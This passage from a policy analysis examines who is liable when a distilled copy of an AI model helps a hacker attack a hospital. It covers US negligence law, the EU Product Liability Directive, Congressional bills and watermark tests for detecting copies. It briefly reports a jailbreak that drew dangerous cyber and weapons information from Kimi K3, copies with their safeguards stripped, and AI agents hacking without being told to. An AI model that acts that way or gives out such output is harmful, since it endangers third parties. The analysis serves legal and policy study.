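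### The host

The host is probably the best defendant for the patient to sue in the United States. It had a continuing relationship with the attacker, could see the requests, and could have added filters or closed the account. The developer of the source model had no control over the attack, and the copier gave up most of its control when it published the weights.

The host may also have had specific notice of the danger. 葉 (2026) reports in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* that the British security company Mindgard got Kimi K3 to produce dangerous information about cyberattacks, assassinations and biological weapons. After such a public finding, a company offering the same model without filters would struggle to argue that misuse was unexpected.

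A host can argue in its defense that it only rents out computing power and that the user lied about what he was doing. This argument would be more convincing from a cloud company that rents out empty servers than from one that chose the model, advertised it and charged for each answer. The host's terms of service probably forbid hacking, but they don't bind the patient, who never agreed to them. It is uncertain in many states whether a hosted model is a product or a service, so the patient would probably rely mainly on negligence.

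Making the host pay also makes economic sense, because the host can charge its customers slightly more and buy insurance. A developer that gives its weights away has no sales revenue to cover the cost of accidents, much as the maker of an original drug earns nothing from generic sales. But this reasoning only works when there is a host. A careful criminal would download the weights instead, leaving the copier as the only company to sue.

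### The user

The user's liability is the only settled part of the case. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, makes it a crime to knowingly enter a computer without authorisation. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, explains that people who use software to commit this crime can be charged just as if they had hacked by hand. He describes cases in which an AI agent broke into a system without being told to as harder, because prosecutors must prove intent.

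The Act also lets the hospital sue the hacker for its losses, but it expressly bars claims for negligently designed software. That exclusion protects the copier from such claims under the Act, but it doesn't stop the patient from suing under state law.

A hacker often has no money, or nobody can find him. Suppose the patient wins $5 million and a jury assigns 80% of the blame to the user, 10% to the copier and 10% to the host. In a state with joint and several liability, she could collect the full amount from the host, which could then try to recover the others' shares. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the host would owe her $500,000. Many states mix the two rules, so the amount she can collect could depend more on where the attack happened than on who was most at fault.

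### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

European law is about to become more favorable to the patient. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, whether people download it or use it over the internet. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) report that the EU corrected this date from 9 December in the original text. Copies already on sale, such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, would probably stay under the old rules unless someone substantially modifies them later.

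The patient would have to prove that the copy was defective and caused her injury, but not that anyone was careless. The hospital could not use the Directive, which compensates only individuals and excludes property they use exclusively for work. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise notes that the rules cover injuries to people but not money an AI agent loses. The hospital would instead have to rely on national negligence or contract law. The European Commission withdrew an earlier proposal, the AI Liability Directive, that would have made some fault-based claims easier. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps this left. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament disagree about bringing such rules back.

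The Directive is particularly useful when a copy comes from abroad, because it lets the patient sue other companies if the manufacturer is outside the EU. The table applies the Directive's rules to the hospital case.

| Company | When it could be liable under the Directive |
|---|---|
| Copier | As the manufacturer, if it supplied the copy as part of a commercial activity |
| European company that imports the copy | If the copier is outside the EU |
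| Host | As the manufacturer, if it sells the copy under its own name or substantially modifies it |
| Distributor | If it fails to name a responsible company in the EU within a month of the patient's request |
| Online marketplace | In the same way as a distributor, if consumers would reasonably think that it supplied the product itself |
| Source's developer | Probably not, unless a court treats the source's outputs as a component of the copy |

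The argument that the source model's developer is liable as a component maker is weak. A component's maker is liable only if the component was defective and the product's manufacturer integrated it or had control over its integration. A copier chooses to train on the source's answers, but the Directive doesn't treat information as a product, and a correct answer about programming isn't defective just because it helped train a dangerous model.

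The copier will probably invoke the exemption for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A student who publishes a distilled model as a hobby should qualify. It is less clear whether a company qualifies if it gives away the weights and also sells access to the same model, since the free version advertises the paid one. Many open-weight models also come without their training data or with restrictions on use, so a court might not regard them as open-source software. A company that builds free software into a commercial product is liable for that product even when the software's author is exempt, so the exemption wouldn't protect the host.

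### Proving that the copy was defective

Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court would consider how people could reasonably be expected to use the product. That includes some misuse, but the Directive's example is a distracted machine operator rather than a criminal. The copier could therefore argue that its model worked properly and the user abused it. However, if the missing safeguards count as a defect, the copier can't reduce its liability by blaming a hacker who misused the model, because the Directive doesn't allow a reduction when a third party also contributed to the harm.

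The patient can ask the court to order a company to disclose evidence once she has presented a plausible case. This could give her the copier's test results, its records of known jailbreaks and the host's logs. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Lanphear and colleagues add that a court can require the evidence in a form that is easy to understand, which may oblige a company to organise its records before handing them over.

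The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. A copier that skipped an evaluation required by the AI Act might trigger this presumption, though lawyers could dispute whether the Act's duties for general-purpose models are product safety requirements. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. The company can rebut each of these presumptions with evidence.

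Most countries allow a defence for dangers that nobody could have discovered when the product came out. This defence would rarely help a copier, because it depends on what science as a whole could have discovered, and UK AISI and CAISI have shown that testers can measure a model's hacking ability before its weights are public.

### Which countries have adopted it

A directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries are late in passing them. According to Lanphear and colleagues, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by September 2026.

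| Progress by September 2026 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| Early steps | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Of the remaining countries, Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were furthest along and expected to adopt their laws in the autumn. Austria had consulted the public on a draft by 12 November but still had no government bill in parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*. In a country that misses the deadline, a patient generally can't enforce the Directive directly against a private company. Judges there must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as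 far as they can, but they can't rewrite a statute that clearly excludes software.

The national laws will also differ in ways that matter for AI. Finland does not allow the defense for undiscoverable dangers. The Finnish and Swedish drafts drop the word "excessive" from the rule about difficulties of proof, which might help claimants who can't explain how a model works. Lanphear and colleagues, who write for lawyers defending companies, question whether the Directive permits this change and expect claimants to look for the most favorable country.

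### Bills in Congress

The United States has no federal liability law for AI. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules for keeping AI safe, although experts doubt that existing law covers AI agents that act on their own. Members of Congress have proposed several changes to that law.

| Proposal | Status | Effect on liability |
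|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced in September 2025 and referred to the Senate Judiciary Committee | Federal right to sue AI developers, and sometimes deployers, for defective products |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Introduced by 1 October 2026 | Civil and criminal liability for developers and operators of agents that hack |
| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft of October 2026 | Makes it easier for third parties to sue the developers of agents |
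| Trump America AI Act | Discussion draft, as of March 2026 | Duty of care for developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm |

Durbin and Hawley's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* deals most directly with foreign developers. It would bar a foreign company from making any AI system available in the United States until the company appoints an agent there to receive legal papers. An agent would make it easier to start a lawsuit, but wouldn't ensure that the company has money in the United States to pay a judgment. The ban also wouldn't remove weights that people had already downloaded.

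The bill's rule on missing developers would probably matter more in the hospital case. If a court has no power over the developer, or the developer is insolvent, a deployer can owe the same damages in its place. An American company that hosted a Chinese copy could therefore have to pay for the copier's mistakes and then try to recover the money in China. This would give hosts a strong reason to check a copy's testing and safeguards before offering it, but they might also stop offering foreign open-weight models that are safe.

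Under the bill's definitions, the copier would be a developer because it produced the copy, and the host would be a deployer because it operates the copy for others. The source model's developer didn't design, produce, own or modify the copy, so the bill doesn't appear to apply to it. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* dates the bill's introduction to 29 September 2025, and BillTrack50 lists its referral to the committee as the last action.

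Hawley's newer bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, would come closer to a rule about missing safeguards. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that Hawley introduced it with Senator Chris Murphy. As 葉 describes it, the bill would amend the federal hacking law to make developers liable if they knew or should have known that their agent was capable of hacking and failed to take reasonable measures against it. The words "should have known" matter for copies because a developer couldn't avoid liability by declining to test its model.

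Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would help people who, like the patient, never used the AI system that harmed them, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026) describes Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act as a move towards product liability for AI.

Congress could also make claims harder by overriding state law. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators were discussing a federal duty of care and a provision overriding state AI laws. A House draft in June proposed a three-year bar on state laws about AI development, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Whether either would block the patient's lawsuit would depend on whether its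 wording covered general negligence law or only statutes written for AI. The drug cases show why the wording matters, because the patients in *Mensing* lost their state claims even though Congress had never expressly abolished them.

### Strict liability for publishing weights

Some legal scholars want to remove the need to prove carelessness or a defect. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Senate hearing in September that state negligence and product liability law could already support claims over AI, but he also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. Weil (2026) argues in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* that existing law is inadequate. In earlier academic work, he proposed treating the development of some advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category that traditionally includes blasting with explosives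 and in which people are liable for the damage they cause even if they took every reasonable precaution.

Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities applies only if the activity remains very risky even when the defendant is careful. Publishing the weights of a dangerous copy fits that requirement well, because a developer can't prevent strangers from removing the safeguards. But the activity must also be uncommon, and people publish and download open-weight models every day. Courts have mostly refused to apply the doctrine to gun sales, where the danger also comes from what buyers do. For now, this kind of liability for open-weight models is a proposal rather than existing law.

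The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group focused on the risks of advanced AI, has drafted a model state bill on these lines. A frontier developer that released weights would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any later use or derivative model for five years. Hosts and users would be exempt. If the harm in the hospital case were serious enough for the bill to apply, the patient would therefore lose their most practical defendant. The AI LEAD Act takes the opposite approach, in which the host can pay when the developer is out of reach, so it would give victims a better chance of compensation when the copier has no assets in the United States.

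The word "derivative" could also cause problems if it covered distilled models, because DeepSeek could then be liable for harm from any model trained on its open-weight R1, including models it had never heard of. That clause would not cover a closed model such as Claude, because its developer never released the weights. The Future of Life Institute's separate draft product liability bill (2026) is narrower. It would treat frontier developers as manufacturers unless a third party had substantially altered the model, which should protect the original model's developer in most cases of copying.

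Developers of open-weight models object that strict liability would discourage them from publishing weights. According to 葉, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that they strengthen defences and increase transparency. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks open models are more likely to have the opposite effect. Limiting strict liability to models with proven dangerous abilities would exempt most useful models, but it would work only if someone had evaluated the model before its release.

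## Identifying copies and enforcing duties on their makers

A law can give the makers of copied models special duties only if someone can identify the copies. A model's weights carry no label identifying its source, and the House Homeland Security Committee warns that companies can build a model into other products without disclosing its origin.

### Account and traffic records

The source model's developer has the most direct evidence, because a copier has to send it many requests. Anthropic identified who ran the campaigns it announced in February by matching internet addresses, technical details attached to requests, and signs that supposedly separate accounts worked together, such as shared payment methods. Some of the technical details led to specific researchers at DeepSeek, and others matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's traffic fitted its published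 product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

A single request used to copy a model usually looks harmless. Anthropic's example is a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which becomes suspicious only when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Developers could see more of the pattern by pooling their records, as the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that developers have shared little because they are unsure what antitrust law lets competitors exchange.

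Account records show who collected the answers, but they can't prove that anyone trained a model on those answers. The records also belong to a competitor of the accused company, and Anthropic doesn't estimate in its statement how often such attributions are wrong. Anthropic does report a false-positive rate below 0.1% for the narrower task of detecting attempts to extract Claude's capabilities, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. If that rate applies to individual requests, 10 million innocent requests could produce up to 10,000 false alarms, so one alarm would be poor grounds for a sanction.

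### Watermarks that survive training

A developer can also watermark its model's answers so that a model trained on them picks up the watermark. In a common scheme, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine which possible next tokens are "green" and which are "red," and the developer's model slightly favors the green ones. A model trained on enough of this text learns the same preference. Researchers call a watermark that transfers this way "radioactive."

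*How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) explains how to test for this. An investigator feeds the marked text into the suspect model and counts how often the token it predicts next is green. If γ is the share of tokens on the green list, and S is the share of green tokens among n predictions, the result is

z = (S − γ) / √(γ(1 − γ)/n).

A model that never trained on the marked text should score close to zero. Suppose half of all tokens are green and the investigator collects 10,000 independent predictions. If 52% of them are green, z is 4. A score at least that high would occur by chance about once in 30,000 tests.

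A careless version of the test can flag a model that is not a copy. The suspect model may repeat a green phrase only because the phrase appeared earlier in its input. The source model must also apply the watermark to each token separately. If it instead selects whole passages that happen to contain many green tokens, another model with similar language patterns will tend to predict those tokens too.

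This test requires the suspected copy's prediction at every position, which is easy to obtain when the weights are public but often impossible to obtain from a hosted model. *TextSeal* (2026) applies the test to a student model with 3 billion weights, trained on a larger model's solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems.

Other methods need only text from the suspect model. For *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), researchers had a watermarked model continue 40,000 passages, then trained a Llama model, the student, on the continuations. The watermark transferred to the student's own writing. However, the test also flagged students of an unmarked teacher slightly more often than the intended 1%, so the paper recommends including such students when setting the threshold. *Watermark Basins* (2026) reports better control of false alarms. Their rate matched the one researchers had chosen when they tried 100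 secret keys on 65 combinations of model and randomness setting, none involving a copy of the protected teacher.

A watermark can pass to a student model that never sees the source model's text. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), the source only scored the student's answers, but the student still picked up a mark that was detectable in the form of its answers and in how it solved problems. This could matter for DeepSeek, which allegedly used Claude as a grader, but only if Claude's grades had carried such a mark.

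*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) sets out what a usable watermark has to achieve. For some small number ε,

Pr(the test flags a marked copy) ≥ 1 − ε, and

Pr(the test flags an unmarked model) ≤ ε.

The watermark must also cost neither the source nor the student more than ε in accuracy. Otherwise paying customers would get worse answers too.

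### Fingerprints and other statistical traces

A fingerprint is a recognisable pattern in a model's answers to particular questions. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) tests one tied to school mathematics. Researchers trained student models on 1,000 of the source model's answers and asked each student 100 test questions. When only 50 of the training answers concerned mathematics, the fingerprint appeared in 57 responses, above the 22 needed for a match. It appeared in none when the training data contained no mathematics, and in none of the responses to general questions used as a control. A negative result can't clear a model, because its maker may have collected answers only on other subjects.

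Some methods need no mark planted in advance. *Stemma* (2026) uses the source model's probabilities for possible next tokens to choose revealing questions, then needs only text replies from the suspect model. It assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect to the test, so its results are less informative when a company is trying to hide a copy. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) warns that methods based on similar outputs aren't always reliable. Its own method uses the order of the developer's training data, because models tend to remember examples from later in training better. If that order was shuffled randomly, an unrelated model would match it only by coincidence, so investigators can calculate the exact chance of a false match.

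| Evidence | What the investigator needs | Reported errors |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's account records | The source developer's logs | No error rate for naming the company responsible |
| *WoE Wrote It?* | The source's marked model and the suspect's text | False alarms slightly above the 1% target |
| *Watermark Basins* | The secret key and the suspect's text | False alarms at the chosen rate |
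| *The Shape of Ownership* | Replies to 100 questions | No false matches on control questions, but no detection without mathematics in the training data |

### From a match to a legal finding

Even a 1% false-alarm rate is high for screening. Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 models, of which 20 are copies, and the test detects 90% of copies. The regulator would correctly flag 18 models and wrongly flag about 10, so more than a third of its accusations would be false. If it compared each model with ten possible sources, using independent tests, an innocent model would have almost a 10% chance of at least one false match. A much stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more copies.

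Even a true match may not mean that a model is a copy in the relevant sense. AI-written text is common on the internet, so a developer can train on some of a rival's answers without seeking them out. The mathematics fingerprint appeared after 50 examples, far fewer than most people would call a substantial part of a commercial model's training. The source model's owner may also have given permission.

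In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government was finding American models' watermarks in many Chinese models (Fedasiuk 2026, *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*). That could be strong evidence of copying, but outsiders would need the models' names and the tests' error rates to judge it.

A simpler approach is to make developers declare whose outputs they trained on. The EU already requires a summary of training data, but this doesn't necessarily tell the public which model a product is built on. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* warns that Europeans could use chatbots built on Chinese models without knowing it. A company that copied in secret might lie in its declaration, but a penalty for false declarations would discourage this, and regulators could spot-check declarations with watermark tests.

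### Whether origin should matter

A duty to test could instead depend on what a model can do, which would require no proof of copying. For example, all widely released models could undergo a cheap screening test. The American think tank CNAS (2026) argues for judging Chinese systems by what they can do as well as by how far they trail American ones.

A model's origin is also a poor guide to its capabilities. Fedasiuk argues that distillation explains less of China's recent progress than many in Washington believe, and that DeepSeek's R1 was efficient mainly because of a change in its own training. If he is right, a law aimed only at copies would miss many capable models. It would also encourage developers to hide which models they copied, making it harder to warn them when someone finds a flaw in the original.

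Knowing a model's origin is still useful for deciding what to test first, because a wrong guess would lead only to an unnecessary test. A mistaken sanction could ruin a company, so testing duties should depend on measured capability instead.

### What the American measures do

Current American policy mainly addresses the copying itself. The White House's science office set out its plans in NSTM-4, a memorandum it sent to government departments on 23 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. The memorandum commits the administration to sharing information with American AI companies, helping them coordinate and develop defences, and exploring ways to hold foreign copiers accountable. None of these commitments would require anyone to test a copy, although the memorandum recognises the safety problem. In a passage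 quoted by ASIS International, it says that distillation lets foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models".

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), H.R. 8283, would add penalties. As introduced, it defines a "model extraction attack" as unauthorised extraction of a closed American model's abilities to build or improve another model. The definition requires that the copier got around access controls, used fraudulent accounts or broke terms of service that forbid such training. Officials could infer the copier's purpose from the volume and pattern of requests, or from how their timing fits another model's development. The definition excludes training that the source model's owner has authorised.

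The Secretary of State would have 180 days to identify the attackers and would publish their names. A government committee would then have to vote on whether to add companies responsible for attacks made after this assessment to the Entity List. The required vote wouldn't cover the 2026 campaigns, because they came before the assessment. The president could freeze the American assets of companies behind earlier attacks, but wouldn't have to.

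The bill as introduced doesn't require a copy's maker to measure the copy's dangerous abilities, add safeguards or report harm. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) lists no such duty in its summary of the bill as amended by the House Foreign Affairs Committee. A company could comply if it stopped copying American models but kept offering an untested copy it had already made. The bill also wouldn't apply to someone who copied an open-weight model.

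The committee approved the bill by 43 votes to none, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. It still wasn't law on 15 November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged the federal government to pass it. Zhou reports that by mid-October the government had not added any Chinese open-weight developer to the Entity List over distillation. Zhipu, already on the list for other reasons, still released GLM-5.3's weights. Listing can limit a company's supply of chips and software, but it doesn't make the company's models safer.

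A separate proposal in the Senate's defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models from ten named Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, or models substantially derived from theirs, for example by distillation. Enforcing the ban on derived models would require the same proof of copying, but with the Chinese model as the source. Like H.R. 8283, the proposal is based on a model's origin and includes no test of its capabilities.

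### Arguments over the bill

In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, written for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado supports H.R. 8283 but thinks it defines extraction too broadly. The definition relies on terms of service, which are private contracts that differ between companies, change often and may forbid harmless conduct. Maldonado would limit the definition to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction.

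The bill's wording supports this criticism. Its definition of an "entity of concern" includes any foreign person who carries out a model extraction attack, wherever they live. A French student who trained a small model on Claude's answers, against Anthropic's terms, could therefore qualify for the public list. The government would probably ignore the student, but Maldonado is right that sanctions shouldn't depend on a clause a company can rewrite at will. She also wants the government to publish a summary of the evidence against each listed company, since competitors would probably supply much of it. She wants explicit protection for academic and security research as well.

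Supporters reply that copying is cheap and copiers face only mild consequences. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, argue that detection without penalties invites more copying. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, says the bill would close a loophole in chip export controls, which Chinese companies can get around by distilling American models instead of training their own from scratch. *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* gives the bill's assessment as much weight as its penalties. The public record doesn't yet show how much any particular lab depends on distillation, and an official finding could help settle the question. Making sanctions optional would also leave room to bargain with companies that agree to stop.

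Hansen argues that slowing foreign rivals would give American companies time to test their own models properly. This would improve safety only if the companies used the time for testing, which the bill doesn't require. Slower copying would more reliably help defenders, by making open-weight models lag further behind closed ones.

Technical defences may already be causing some delay. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said protections against distillation had partly delayed Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5. Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in the meantime. A separate American rule, which took effect on 19 November, restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more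 if it loses that access entirely.

China has threatened to retaliate. In July, Bessent warned that sanctions and Entity List designations were possible. China's Commerce Ministry then accused Washington of "AI hegemonism" and promised "all necessary measures" against any action that caused substantive harm, according to AsiaOne's *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026). It didn't specify the measures. Punishing Chinese companies could also make it harder to get their cooperation on safety testing. A testing rule that applied equally to American models would be easier to defend as a safety measure.

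### Where a safety duty could apply

A foreign developer is the best party to test its own model, because it has the training records and can still change the model before release, but it is also the hardest to compel. The EU can threaten to keep a company's products off its market, but this matters less to a company that gives away its model weights and earns its money in China than to one that sells in the EU.

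Hosts and cloud providers are easier to reach. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an article by a former State Department official, proposes testing standards mainly for them and for companies that build models into software. Hosts and cloud providers currently promise little. Microsoft is the only major provider that has publicly claimed to have tested a Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1. Microsoft's documentation now says that models it doesn't sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", and leaves risk assessment to the customer.

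A law could bar hosts from offering a powerful model until someone has evaluated it. Kimi K3's licence requires a model-hosting business with annual revenue above $20 million to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, and the host could make test results a condition of signing. The cost of testing might discourage small hosts, so the law could exempt those below a certain number of users or let several hosts share one evaluation.

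Importers and large business users are a weaker place to intervene. The Commerce Department already has powers over foreign technology, which it used to ban Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2024 and to restrict Chinese connected vehicles in 2025. It could use them to stop American companies from hosting particular models. Large buyers could insist on tested models, which would give developers a commercial reason to test. But a company that uses a copy for customer service is unlikely to use it to attack a hospital. The House committee investigated companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash, and found that American businesses' use of Chinese models is widespread but hard to track.

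None of these duties would stop someone who downloads the weights and runs them privately. The House report says an attacker breached several large South Korean financial institutions in the autumn with a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If the attacker ran the model on private machines, a duty on hosts would have made no difference.

Once a model's weights are public, the government can test it without the developer's cooperation. CNAS wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. That would be enough time for a first screening but not for a thorough evaluation, especially in biology. The former official recalls that CAISI tested R1 within a week but that the results went unpublished for months. He or she estimates that $60 million a year would pay for a robust operation with regular tests of Chinese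 models. The Congressional Budget Office expects H.R. 8283 to cost about $7 million a year.

CAISI may need stable leadership as much as money. Representative Khanna (2026) complained in August that the agency had no permanent leader and that one appointee had lost the job after four days.

Public testing also shifts the cost from the copier to taxpayers, though a fee on large hosts could recover some of it. The testing usually comes too late to stop the first downloads. For an open-weight copy from abroad, the most workable arrangement is probably for the government to test the model and for hosts to respond to the results by adding filters or refusing to offer it. This would protect the public from most hosted use and warn defenders about the rest.

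### Licensed distillation

Licensed distillation comes closest to the bargain for generic drugs. The original model's developer would share its safety evidence and let the copier train on that model's answers. In return, the copier would pay a fee, test its own model, maintain agreed safeguards and report serious incidents. Both companies would know the new model was a copy, so nobody would need a watermark to prove it.

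A licence would give the copier legal safety, and it could also include Claude's full reasoning, which Anthropic now protects from ordinary customers. 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* reports that in Anthropic's tests, a model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, compared with 71.8% for one trained on summaries. With enough access to the source, the copier might also qualify for the EU's shorter assessment.

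Wildeford and Bearman note that Google Cloud and OpenAI already offer their customers official ways to distil models, and H.R. 8283 exempts authorised training. Shared safety evidence and duties for the copier are still missing. A standard licence, written with a regulator, could provide both.

But the owner of a leading model may have little interest in helping a rival. A generic drug maker doesn't need the original company's consent, and Congress compensated original makers with years of exclusivity. An AI developer can refuse to license its model, or use safety conditions as an excuse to weaken a competitor. Congress could require licensing after a fixed period, but by then the model might be too old for anyone to want. American companies would also need their government's agreement to license models to Chinese rivals, which looks unlikely while it treats distillation as a security threat.

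A copier will pay for a licence only if copying without one is harder or riskier. Penalties and technical defences could therefore support a safety system even though they impose no safety duties themselves. Anthropic's early results are encouraging. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports a large fall in the data copiers can collect, and the company says it turned away substantial revenue to achieve this. But copiers can move to a less protected model if other developers don't adopt similar defences.

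A licence binds only the companies that sign it, not the people who download a copy's weights. The developer of the source model could therefore forbid licensees from publishing those weights, or allow it only after the copy has passed hostile fine-tuning tests.
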